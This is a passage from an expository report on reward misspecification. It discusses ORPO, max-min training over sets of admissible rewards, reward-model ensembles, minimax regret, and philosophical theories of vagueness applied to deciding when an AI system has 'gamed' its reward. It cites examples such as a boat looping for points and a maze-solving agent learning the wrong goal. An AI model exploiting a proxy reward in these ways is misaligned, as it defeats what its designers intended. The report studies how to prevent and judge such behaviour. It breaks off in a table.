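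Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ask about behaviour that matters. They train a policy on the designer's proxy, then ask people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy. From the answers they learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers rewards that were too high, then repeat the process. They tested the method in four simulated environments with simulated answers. After two rounds, it did better than every alternative in three environments and matched the best of them in the fourth, traffic control. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, using an ensemble of reward models to find the most uncertain comparisons. But the method produces a single repaired reward, so it doesn't preserve any remaining ambiguity.

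### Staying close to the reference policy

When there is nobody to ask, the designer can limit how far the system departs from behaviour she already trusts. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a penalty based on occupancy measures. If μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ that of the reference policy, their measure of the difference is

χ² = E[ μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

where E averages over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy often visits pairs that the reference policy rarely does. Training then maximizes

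J(π, P) − λ √χ²

where the theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy P. The less the proxy correlates with the true reward, the heavier the penalty. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO.

Developers of language models usually penalize a model when its choices at each step differ from those of a reference policy, using a measure called KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient to show why this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Occupancy measures reflect the change in blood glucose because they include the states that the choices lead to.

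In that environment, the true reward was about −72,600 under the reference policy and −599,000 after training on the proxy with no penalty. The usual penalty on choices gave −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy, and ORPO gave −47,600. For a chatbot that answers once, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the formula matters. χ² gave 16.94 and KL divergence gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. Each penalty result uses the best strength for that type, and finding that strength required the true reward.

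### The worst reward in the correlation set

ORPO optimizes one proxy and adds a penalty. Liu and colleagues instead train a policy against the worst-case reward function in the correlation set, which contains every reward function with correlation r to the proxy on the state-action pairs the reference policy visits.

They show that this worst case has a simple formula. If we rescale every reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, each member of the set is rP + √(1 − r²) Z, where Z is uncorrelated with the proxy P. A policy's return is therefore

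r J(π, P) + √(1 − r²) J(π, Z)

The proxy's contribution is the same for every member, so only Z can make things worse. The lowest possible value of J(π, Z) depends on how far the policy departs from the reference policy. The ratio μ/μ₀ has a variance of χ² over the pairs that the reference policy visits, and the proxy accounts for J(π, P)² of that variance. Since Z must be uncorrelated with the proxy, it can exploit only the rest. The worst-case return is

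r J(π, P) − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − J(π, P)²)

and training makes this as large as possible. The first term is the part of the proxy gain that carries over to every reward in the set. The second is a penalty for any change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for.

Suppose r is 0.6 and two policies both raise the proxy by 1 standard deviation. The first has χ² = 1.25, so its worst-case return is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The second has χ² = 2, so its worst-case return is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The reference policy has a return of 0 under every reward in the set, so only the first policy is sure to improve on it.

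In general, a policy that raises the proxy beats the reference policy under every reward in the set exactly when

J(π, P)² / χ² > 1 − r²

The left side is the share of the change in behaviour that the proxy accounts for. It has to exceed 19% at r = 0.9, but 91% at r = 0.3, which leaves very little room for side effects.

The formula guarantees a minimum improvement under every reward in the set. For the same policy, this minimum is at least as high as the one Laidlaw and colleagues prove. But both guarantees require the new policy to stay within the pairs the reference policy visits.

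This condition is hard to check in practice. A neural network estimates the ratio μ/μ₀ by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The theoretical bound on its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. In the pandemic and insulin environments, the network found no pairs that the reference policy had missed, but Liu and colleagues admit that it may have failed to detect them.

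### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering simulators, and on a language model. For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The table gives worst-case returns in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0, and true rewards in each environment's own units. The true rewards come from new runs, so they differ from those Laidlaw and colleagues report.

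| Environment | r | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
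| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments. It also beat the reference policy on the true reward in all five, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic simulator. But in traffic, tomato watering and the language model, max-min training improved the true reward by only about two thirds to three quarters as much as ORPO did.

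Part of ORPO's disadvantage came from a poorly trained network for estimating μ/μ₀. When Liu and colleagues trained that network for longer, ORPO's worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 in the insulin simulator. In tomato watering it improved to −1.09, better than the worst case with max-min training.

All the worst cases in the table are negative, so none of these policies is sure to beat the reference policy across the correlation set. The reference policy scores 0 on the max-min objective, so by that measure alone the designer would have done better to keep it. An exact solution would score at least 0, so training must have fallen well short of the best policy. The gains in true reward are real, but they are under one particular reward function in each environment, and the max-min guarantee does not explain them.

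The choice of r also matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues repeated max-min training in four environments at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. It beat the reference policy on the true reward at only two of the nine values in traffic, three each in the pandemic and insulin simulators, and five in tomato watering. ORPO with matching penalties did so at seven values in traffic but none in tomato watering, where matching allowed only a narrow range of penalties. A designer who doesn't know r therefore has a good chance of training a policy that does worse than the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value of r, or looking for a policy with small regret across all values, which they leave to future work.

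They also trained policies against only the rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In the pandemic simulator, the resulting policy scored at least +0.65 under every such reward built from the proxy's own features, and its true reward of −9.90 was the best of any method. When they added the political cost of lockdowns as a feature, its worst case fell to −0.17. This approach works well if the designer knows what she cares about and is unsure only of the weights. She can also see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects. In traffic, for example, most of the weight went to the distance between cars.

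Liu and colleagues mention training for the average over many sampled rewards as a more direct alternative. This would be a mistake for the full correlation set. The Z and −Z terms cancel out in an evenly weighted average, so a system trained on it would have the same incentives on familiar pairs as one trained on the proxy.

### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models often approximate a set of rewards by training several reward models on human preferences and combining their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining them are closely related. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. All three are limits or approximations of

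−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where r is now a model's score for a response, E averages over the models, and β controls the amount of caution. One can picture an adversary who shifts weight towards the models with low scores and pays a penalty for doing so. If β is very large, the adversary can hardly move and the result is the mean. If β is close to 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models wrongly give a bad response a score of 1, while the other two give it 0. All ten give an ordinary response 0.7. The bad response has a mean score of 0.8, so training on the mean favors it. With β = 0.5, the formula gives the bad response 0.59, so training favors the ordinary one. Subtracting variance also favors the ordinary response at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it gives the bad response −0.09, lower than any of the ten models' scores.

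Hahami and colleagues offer theory but no experiments. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise builds disagreement between reward models into training. In Liu and colleagues' language model experiment, an ensemble raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12. ORPO and max-min training both raised it more, although the ensemble had the highest proxy score of the three.

An ensemble of this kind may also be a poor substitute for an admissible set. Its members usually estimate the same reward from similar data, so they differ because of chance in training, not because the designer's intent allows several versions. If the designer never decided whether an answer should be brief or thorough, ten reward models might still all score thorough answers higher.

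In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a single reward model and lower its score for unfamiliar responses, which amounts to taking the bottom of a range of possible scores. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When its prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They then have a language model write up to 512 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score after the penalty.

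On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with a pool of 512 answers, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the reward model scores highly. The penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%. On harder reasoning tasks, which the second network had not seen in training, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. But ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks.

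### Minimax regret across situations

Minimax regret can also help when the reward is right but training covers too few situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that stay capable in new situations but pursue a goal that happened to match the intended one in training. In the paper's example, a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead.

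Training for the best average return allows a mouse to head for the corner of a maze whether or not the cheese is there, because this lowers the average only slightly if the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible policy. A mouse that always heads for the corner will then face mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with nearly minimal worst-case regret is nearly optimal by the true reward, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

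In two of the three simulated worlds tested, ordinary training went wrong unless about 10% of the training mazes separated the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. Regret-based training worked at 1% in the cheese-in-the-corner world. The strongest version, which was given the best possible return in each maze, worked in every world even when as few as one maze in 100,000 separated the goals. When the program estimated the best return from experience instead, one version did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world, because high returns there were too rare for the estimates to be accurate.

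The adversary here varies the situation, not the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in exactly the mazes where the two goals conflict, and they name the case where the true goal is unclear in such mazes as future work. A designer with an admissible set could still use the adversary to find situations where the best behaviour depends on which admissible reward is used, and decide what the system should do in them before it encounters them.

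### What caution costs

A system trained to stay near a reference policy will miss some good ideas. Suppose a Go program makes a single decision, and human players choose a certain brilliant move once in 10,000 games. A policy that always plays it has χ² = 9,999. At r = 0.9, the move's proxy score would have to be about 44 standard deviations above average before max-min training preferred it to ordinary play. A disastrous move that people play equally rarely would get the same penalty.

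Yu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that keep a model's whole distribution of answers close to normal. They say these methods block better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their penalty is milder and applies to each answer separately, but it still measures how unfamiliar an answer is rather than how harmful it is.

Liu and colleagues blame excessive caution for their poor results at low values of r. Caution can't be the whole explanation, since a perfectly cautious policy would copy the reference policy and do no worse than it. In traffic at r = 0.1, the max-min policy had a true reward of −1,428, against −1,004 for the reference policy. Preparing for extreme rewards also seems to have made the training problem harder to solve.

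Caution also doesn't protect against an error that every member of the set shares. If all ten reward models give a confident but false answer a score of 1, the mean and the lowest score are both 1 and the variance is 0. Hahami and colleagues note that earlier experiments found such shared failures, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. The policy that scored +0.65 in the pandemic simulator has the same weakness, because none of the rewards it was trained against included political cost.

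### Why a training rule is not a verdict

A good rule for training can be a bad definition of gaming. Max-min training looks at a policy's lowest gain over the reference policy across the set, and avoids the policy if even one admissible reward makes that gain very negative. The verdict "poor under all" depends on the highest gain, which has to be below zero. For the boat race, with the three admissible rewards that value finishing, the gains over ordinary racing are:

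| Behaviour | Lowest gain | Highest gain | Max-min training | Verdict under "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping for points | −2.05 | −0.80 | Avoids it | Poor |
| Unforeseen shortcut | −0.60 | +0.40 | Avoids it | Undecided |

The two rules agree about looping but differ on the shortcut. A designer has a sensible reason to train the boat not to take it, since it might be worse than ordinary racing. But if the boat takes it anyway, she can't say the boat went against her intent, because two of the three acceptable versions of her intent favour the shortcut.

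Using the training rule to judge whether a policy is gaming would give absurd results. Every trained policy in the table of five environments has a negative worst case, so all of them would count as gaming, including the max-min policies that improved the true reward in every environment. Minimax regret would be no better, since it steers the robot away from dusting the shelves, which nobody would call gaming, because dusting might waste a chance to clear the garage.

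The rules differ because a system has to act even when the admissible rewards disagree, whereas a verdict can be left undecided. The effects of a mistake also differ. If the system wrongly avoids a harmless option, the designer loses only what that option would have gained, but a wrong verdict attributes to her a view she doesn't hold.

Adding rewards to the set can therefore only lower a policy's lowest gain and raise its highest, so training becomes more cautious and fewer policies count as gaming. A designer who is unsure whether a harsh reward is admissible might reasonably include it in training as a precaution. Including it will never stop behaviour that is poor under the rest of the set from counting as gaming, but including a lenient reward might, so she needs a better reason to include one when she judges gaming. If her answers eventually narrow the set to a single reward, the lowest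 and highest gains are equal, and only an exact tie is left undecided.

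## Does the set remove the indeterminacy or move it?

Every verdict so far has assumed that the admissible set is given. But a designer who never settled exactly what she wanted may be just as unclear about which reward functions are acceptable ways to make it precise. In that case, the set would only move the indeterminacy from what she wants to which reward functions are admissible. The best arguments on both sides come from philosophers who study vague words such as "bald" and "red", and from economists who study people who cannot always say which of two things they prefer.

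### Truth without precision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* traces the modern idea of a borderline case to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1902 he called a statement vague if the speaker's habits of language don't determine whether she would have included or excluded some possible case, had she thought of it. The uncertainty in such cases, which include Hart's toy car, is not due to anyone's ignorance.

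Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, showed how vague statements can still be true. On his account, known as supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true under every admissible way of making its terms completely precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. For example, "Yul Brynner is bald" is true even though "bald" has no exact meaning, because the actor was bald wherever we sensibly draw the line. Replacing ways of making a word precise with reward functions gives the rule that behaviour is poor when it is poor under every admissible reward.

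Fine objects to the simpler approach of adding "indefinite" as a third label beside "true" and "false", because it loses connections between unclear cases. Take a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line makes it both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both combined sentences join two indefinite parts, so a rule based only on the labels of the parts would have to give them the same label.

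The same thing happens with gaming. In the three-room house, the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together, and the kitchen is worth either 2 or 3. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and bedroom when a human would have cleaned the kitchen, and a second robot, in an identical house, cleans the kitchen when a human would have cleaned the attic and bedroom.

| | Kitchen worth 2 | Kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
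| First robot, compared with its human | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second robot, compared with its human | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Number of robots that did worse | 1 | 1 |

Both cases are undecided, so labeling them one at a time shows only that between zero and two robots did worse. But exactly one did worse, whichever reward is used. Anyone reporting how often a system games its tasks should therefore count the poor episodes under each reward separately and give the range of the counts.

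Critics find this kind of result strange, since exactly one robot did worse but there is no fact about which one. Supervaluationists have to accept similar claims about ordinary words. They agree that a person stops being a child on some day, because this is true wherever one draws the line, but they hold that there is no fact about which day it is.

Another objection is that a statement isn't true just because it would be true if someone made it precise. The designer hasn't adopted any of the admissible rewards, so on this view behaviour that is poor under all of them doesn't go against anything she actually wants. This seems too strict. The gaps in her intent don't excuse the behaviour if she would have to object to it however she filled them.

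Under supervaluationism, showing that a statement isn't true doesn't show that it is false. Failing to establish that a robot gamed its reward therefore doesn't establish that it did what the designer wanted.

This report's "ambiguity reading" is closer to what Fine calls vagueness. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures printed on top of each other, and a vague one to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion". The difference matters when we ask a designer what she meant, because a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she had in mind, but she can't settle a borderline case that way. If the designer had never compared the kitchen with the other two rooms, and now says it was worth 3 all along, she is adding to her original intent rather than reporting it.

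### Preferences with gaps

Economists reached a similar idea in a different way. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that a person can rank any two options. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) dropped this assumption and looked for a single utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that agrees with every preference the person does have.

Such a function exists in many cases, but it doesn't show where the designer's intent is incomplete. The designer of the cleaning robot is sure that the kitchen is worth more than either of the other rooms. A reward that values it at 2.4 is consistent with that, but it also ranks the attic and the bedroom together above the kitchen, which she never decided. Someone who has only this reward function can't tell which of its rankings are hers. A single "true" reward fitted to an incomplete intent has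 the same problem.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. They consider preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions, there is a set U such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the average utility under lottery p. The person's preferences must be transitive, and small changes in the lotteries must not cause sudden reversals. They must also satisfy independence: if she prefers p to q, she still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. She doesn't have to be able to compare everything.

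The theorem carries over to policies because an occupancy measure is a lottery over state-action pairs and the return is its average reward. If a designer can make some comparisons but not others, and her comparisons meet the theorem's conditions, she already has an admissible set, and nobody has to decide separately what is admissible. This is probably the best argument that the set removes the indeterminacy, though it assumes that she can consider lotteries that no policy in her environment could produce.

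Her comparisons don't fully determine the set. A 2002 version of the paper, under the pseudonym Manolo, has a second theorem showing that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after we add all rescaled members, all mixtures of members, all constants, and the limits of these. So if a set has two rewards, which value the kitchen at 2 and at 3, we can add a third that values it at 2.4 or at 2.6 without changing the preferences the set represents. The robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom does better than the human under two of the three rewards if the third is at 2.4, but worse under two of the three if it is at 2.6. The verdict under "all" is the same either way, but the verdict under "most" depends on which third reward we add, and the designer's preferences can't settle that.

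Philosophers have used sets this way too. Isaac Levi argued that someone torn between conflicting values may have several permissible utility functions, and that weighted compromises between them are also permissible. *Value relations revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) discusses a theory of value based on permissible preferences, in which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if we may prefer either. Rabinowicz concedes that his original version faced several objections and proposes a different understanding of preference to avoid them. One objection is that if preferring a thing means judging it to be better, then anyone who prefers either of two things that are on a par is making a mistake. Admissible rewards need the same care, because a reward that values the kitchen at 3 goes further than the designer did. We should treat it as one way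 she could complete her intent, not as a description of what she wants.

### The blurred edge of "admissible"

All of these theories rely on a term such as "admissible" or "permissible", and someone still has to judge what it applies to. Fine acknowledges that his official theory leaves "admissible" undefined. An admissible reward function is an acceptable way of making the designer's intent precise, so deciding which ones are admissible depends on her intent, which was already in doubt.

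The word also has borderline cases. Twilight lies between day and night, but it is no clearer when twilight begins than when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Similarly, a designer may be sure that 2.5 is an acceptable value for the kitchen but unsure whether 1.3 is. Fine accepts that the collection of admissible ways to make a word precise may itself be vague. We would then need a collection of admissible collections, and so on, and he finds no natural place to stop.

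The theorem of Dubra and colleagues doesn't avoid this indeterminacy. It assumes that for any two options, the designer either has a preference or doesn't, but she may hesitate so long that it's unclear whether she has one.

The blurred edge lets us argue that the written reward is admissible. Suppose the designer wrote a proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, while a sensible reward gives 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. We can change the sensible reward into the proxy in a hundred equal steps, each lowering the kitchen's value by 0.02 and the bedroom's by 0.015. No single step seems large enough to make an admissible reward inadmissible, but if none of them does, the proxy is admissible too.

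This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but the designer can't say which. An opponent of the set can reasonably object that it was supposed to spare her this sort of question.

Fine later gave up supervaluationism for the view that vagueness concerns a range of cases, not any single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view implies that someone working through such a range must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular case where she must do so. If this is right, it is a mistake to ask whether a kitchen value of 1.3 is borderline in itself. A verdict of "poor under all" doesn't require an answer if the unclear range ends before any reward that would excuse the behaviour.

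### If the written reward is admissible

The most serious difficulty concerns the last reward in that series, the proxy itself. As the boat race showed, if the set includes the proxy, any behaviour that exploits it becomes acceptable. Nothing would then count as gaming, since gaming means doing well on the proxy.

Excluding the proxy alone is not enough. Suppose that a policy π beats the reference policy π₀ on the proxy P by a margin m, and that another reward R differs from P by at most ε on every state-action pair. The frequencies in an occupancy measure add up to one, so replacing P by R changes each policy's return by at most ε. Therefore

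J(π, R) − J(π₀, R) ≥ m − 2ε

and π still beats the reference policy whenever ε is less than half of m. All of these near-copies have to be inadmissible as well. The more successfully a system exploits its proxy, the larger the region around the proxy that the designer has to rule out.

We can describe exactly which rewards excuse π. They are those for which

Σ [ μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a) ] R(s, a) ≥ 0

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of π and the reference policy. If we think of each reward function as a point with one coordinate per state-action pair, this inequality cuts the space of rewards in half. To call π poor under all is to claim that no admissible reward lies in the half that excuses it. The proxy always lies in that half. For the robot that cleans only the attic, the claim is that no acceptable reward values the attic at least as highly as the kitchen.

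So the definition does need some determinate fact about the designer's intent. At a minimum, she must not have meant the written reward literally. This would refute the proposal if it were meant to work without any facts about intent. But its aim is more modest, and the fact it needs is often easy to establish. The Lego researchers, for example, rewarded height because they thought it would lead to stacking, and they would happily have swapped it for any reward that led to stacking more reliably.

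Sometimes a designer means her reward literally. The organizers of a programming contest might announce that the highest score wins and that any trick is allowed. Their written reward is then admissible, and nothing that maximizes it counts as gaming, which is the correct result. The two sides in the chess dispute disagreed about whether a request to win was meant this literally.

A more radical sceptic could deny that there is ever a fact about whether a designer meant her proxy literally. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that a person's past use of words fits incompatible rules that have agreed in every case so far. Likewise, the designer's proxy and her real aim may have agreed in every case she had considered. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports the same doubt, since behaviour alone is compatible with any reward.

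Neither the set nor the standard definition answers this sceptic, because if nothing rules out the literal reading, the proxy could just as well be the true reward. The set was motivated by a milder doubt, Hart's, who accepted that intent settles the plain cases but thought it leaves others open. To answer Hart, the literal reading only has to be clearly wrong in some cases.

### Agreeing only on an outer boundary

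People who dispute exactly which rewards are admissible can still agree on a verdict. Suppose that a policy is poor under every reward in a large set S:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for every R in S

If a behavior is poor under every reward in S, it is also poor under every reward in any smaller set inside S. The disputants therefore only have to agree that the admissible set lies within S, and can leave its exact boundary unsettled.

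Three people might give different answers when asked what the kitchen is worth. One would accept values from 2 to 3, another from 1.5 to 2.5, and the third can say only that it is above 1.2. They all accept that it is worth more than 1, so they all have to accept that cleaning only the attic was worse. In the hundred-step series, the kitchen's value falls to 1 at the fiftieth step. The line between acceptable and unacceptable rewards can lie anywhere before that step, or be vague, without affecting the verdict.

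Fine considers a similar treatment of higher-order vagueness, in which we count anything that looks like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. He also requires that definitely true statements stay true when we make the language more precise. So when the designer decides more about what she wants, she never overturns a verdict of "poor under all", as long as she is filling gaps and not changing her mind.

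The smaller set must contain at least one reward. If the designer's demands conflict so much that no reward satisfies them all, the set is empty, and every behaviour trivially counts as poor under all admissible rewards. The disputants therefore also have to agree that at least one reward satisfies her demands.

The subset argument doesn't help when behaviour is undecided under the large set, because that behaviour may be poor under one person's smaller set and fine under another's. The argument also becomes less useful as the outer boundary widens. A wide boundary is easy to agree on, but it admits more rewards under which the behaviour might be acceptable, so there are fewer cases where everyone must reach the same verdict. And somebody who thinks an acceptable reward could value the kitchen at 0.9 won't be persuaded by the argument.

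This argument does not support a majority verdict. If behaviour is poor under nine of ten rewards, someone who accepts only the tenth and one of the others gets a tie, and someone who accepts only the tenth finds nothing wrong. The same problem arises for any threshold short of complete agreement, because someone can always keep only the rewards under which the behaviour is acceptable. To defend a verdict under "most", the disputants have to agree on the set and on the weights.

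### Excluding rewards, and doing it in advance

A designer also needs to know much less to exclude a reading of her intent than to select one. She would have to assign a value to every room, spill and broken vase to specify the true reward for a house, but she can reject a robot that cleans only the attic if she knows she would rather have the kitchen clean. People can be certain of a comparison like this without having any view about the numerical values.

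But the designer has to exclude each kind of behaviour separately. Knowing that the kitchen matters more than the attic doesn't settle whether a robot may flood the hall to mop the kitchen faster. She may never have considered a flooded hall, and optimization is good at finding behaviour that designers didn't foresee. Sometimes her other comparisons settle the new case, for instance if she has always cared more about damage than dirt. If nothing she has already decided applies, the case stays undecided until she chooses, as Hart's judge must with the toy car.

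Another way to limit disputes is to write down the set before anyone sees what the system does. Otherwise, a developer embarrassed by some behaviour could add a reward that excuses it, and a critic could remove one that does.

Fixing the set in advance is a problem because its rewards also assign values to things that nobody had in mind. If none of them includes a term for the hall, flooding it counts as harmless under every reward, but only because they all share the same omission. Judges face a related problem with the law. The legal philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson distinguishes whether a borderline case really is drunk driving from whether it should count as drunk driving. No special knowledge helps anyone answer the first question, but someone who knows what the legislators were trying to achieve may be better at answering the second.

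A designer who adds flooding to the set after seeing the hall is answering the second question. That is sensible, and she should use the new set from then on, but her revision doesn't show that the robot went against a settled intention. Likewise, the authorities who banned the flying wedge didn't need to claim that the teams who had used it were cheating. It would be fairest to record two verdicts on the flood, one under each set.

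### Designers who disagree

Most AI systems have more than one designer. Dubra and colleagues mention groups as one reason to study incomplete preferences, since a group may have a different utility function for each member and rank one option above another only when every member does. A design team can similarly pool every member's admissible rewards into one set. Behaviour is then poor under the combined set exactly when it is poor under each member's own set.

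Suppose Ann accepts kitchen values from 2 to 3, while Ben accepts values from 1.2 to 1.5. They have no acceptable reward in common, but they agree that cleaning only the attic, which is worth 1, is worse than cleaning the kitchen. Any weighted average of one of Ann's rewards and one of Ben's also ranks the attic below the kitchen, so they can reject cleaning only the attic without first resolving their disagreement about the kitchen's value.

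If Ben's range runs from 0.8 to 1.5, some of his rewards favour the attic, so the combined set leaves the case undecided, however sure Ann is. Pooling therefore lets any team member block an accusation of gaming. If one member sincerely believes that the proxy was meant literally, the team can never accuse a system of gaming it.

Keeping only the rewards that everyone accepts is no better. Ann and Ben accept none of the same rewards, and under an empty set all behaviour counts as poor. When two people's sets do overlap, the shared set is smaller than either person's own, so behaviour that both regard as undecided may count as poor.

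The team could issue a separate verdict for each member, or give one person the authority to decide what the project is for. Either may work well in practice. But the team can't tell from the set of rewards who has that authority, and the same question arises when a developer and a user want different things from one system.

### A hidden answer or none

So far, an undecided case has meant either that we don't know which reward is true or that none of them is. A third possibility is that one is true but nobody can discover which. Philosophers called epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. Timothy Williamson, an epistemicist, suggests that the boundary of "child" depends on how many speakers use the word, in a way as unpredictable as long-range weather. A designer's words and habits might similarly fix the kitchen's exact value, even though nobody,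 including her, could work it out.

| View of the undecided case | Is there a hidden answer? | Could more evidence reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ignorance | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemicism | Yes | No |
| Ambiguity reading | No | No |

It can be hard to tell which row applies, and it is risky to declare a case ambiguous too soon. The philosopher Israel Scheffler warned against giving up on questions that merely look unanswerable. Anatomists can tell where a snake's tail begins, for example, by finding where the ribs end, even though the question sounds like a joke. It makes sense to ask the designer careful questions before deciding that her intent has a gap.

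The three views also differ over whether we can assign a probability to a robot having gamed its reward. A weight on a reward can be the probability that it is the true one only if there is a hidden fact about which reward is true. An epistemicist can speak of a 70% chance that a robot did worse than the human, even though no evidence will settle the matter, but on the ambiguity reading nobody can. Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear he has just passed the threshold into old age. It seems equally odd to worry that a robot might secretly have gamed its reward when we know everything it did and everything the designer had decided.

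Stephen Schiffer has another account of partial belief in borderline cases. If a man is a borderline case of both "old" and "bald", Schiffer thinks our confidence that he is both should be no lower than our confidence in either alone. With ordinary probabilities, if two unrelated robots each have a 50% chance of having gamed, the chance that both did is 25%, and for ten robots it is about 0.1%. With Schiffer's kind of belief, our confidence that all of them did would stay at 50%. Anyone who assigns numbers to undecided cases and then multiplies or adds them has therefore taken a side in this debate.

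The rules become complicated when a claim mixes both kinds of uncertainty. If we add that the man has an even number of hairs, our confidence should fall, since that is an ordinary fact we don't know. Judgements about AI systems often involve both kinds. We may be unsure whether a log file is complete and also whether the designer's intent covers what the file records.

One probability makes sense on every view, namely that the designer would count the behaviour as gaming if asked. This is an ordinary prediction that we could check by asking her. The probability may depend on how we phrase the question, however. Under the ambiguity reading, it is also a prediction about a decision she has not yet made.

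### Acceptable policies instead of acceptable rewards

A designer could avoid reward functions and specify which behaviour she would accept. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study this idea with a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. They separate what the task is from how Alice conveys it to Bob. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. A reward function conveys the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible return and every other policy has a lower one.

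The advantages of this approach are that Alice doesn't need a common scale or a reference policy and can describe some tasks that no single reward function captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going up, but switching between them is not.

A spelling example shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who lets his students write either "judgment" or "judgement", as long as they stick to one. Suppose the word occurs twice in an essay, and the reward at each place depends only on that place and the spelling chosen there. The two consistent essays then have the same combined reward as the two mixed ones, because each pair uses each spelling once at each place. The consistent essays therefore cannot both score higher than both mixed ones.

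*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a collection of policies is the full set of best policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that pick only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. With two states and two actions, there are 15 non-empty collections of deterministic policies. If every policy visits both states, only nine of them follow this rule.

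Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies only have to score higher than all others. Reward functions can convey more tasks under this standard, but still not the spelling rule. In small random environments, they generated 200 sets of acceptable policies at a time and tested how many a reward function could convey. Under the strict standard, the share was below 100% in nearly every setting, and it fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

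Not every failure is a problem. In one example, Alice accepts one policy but rejects another that differs only in what it would do in a state neither policy ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that the two policies produce the same outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer one. The spelling rule is a more serious problem, because essays with mixed spelling do look different from consistent ones.

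Several rewards together can express what one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is a multidimensional reward function that characterizes it. Two rewards are enough to express the spelling rule. One is the share of places spelled "judgment", and the other is the share spelled "judgement". An essay counts as poor under a reward if it scores less than 0.9.

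| Essay | Reward for "judgment" | Reward for "judgement" | Poor under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
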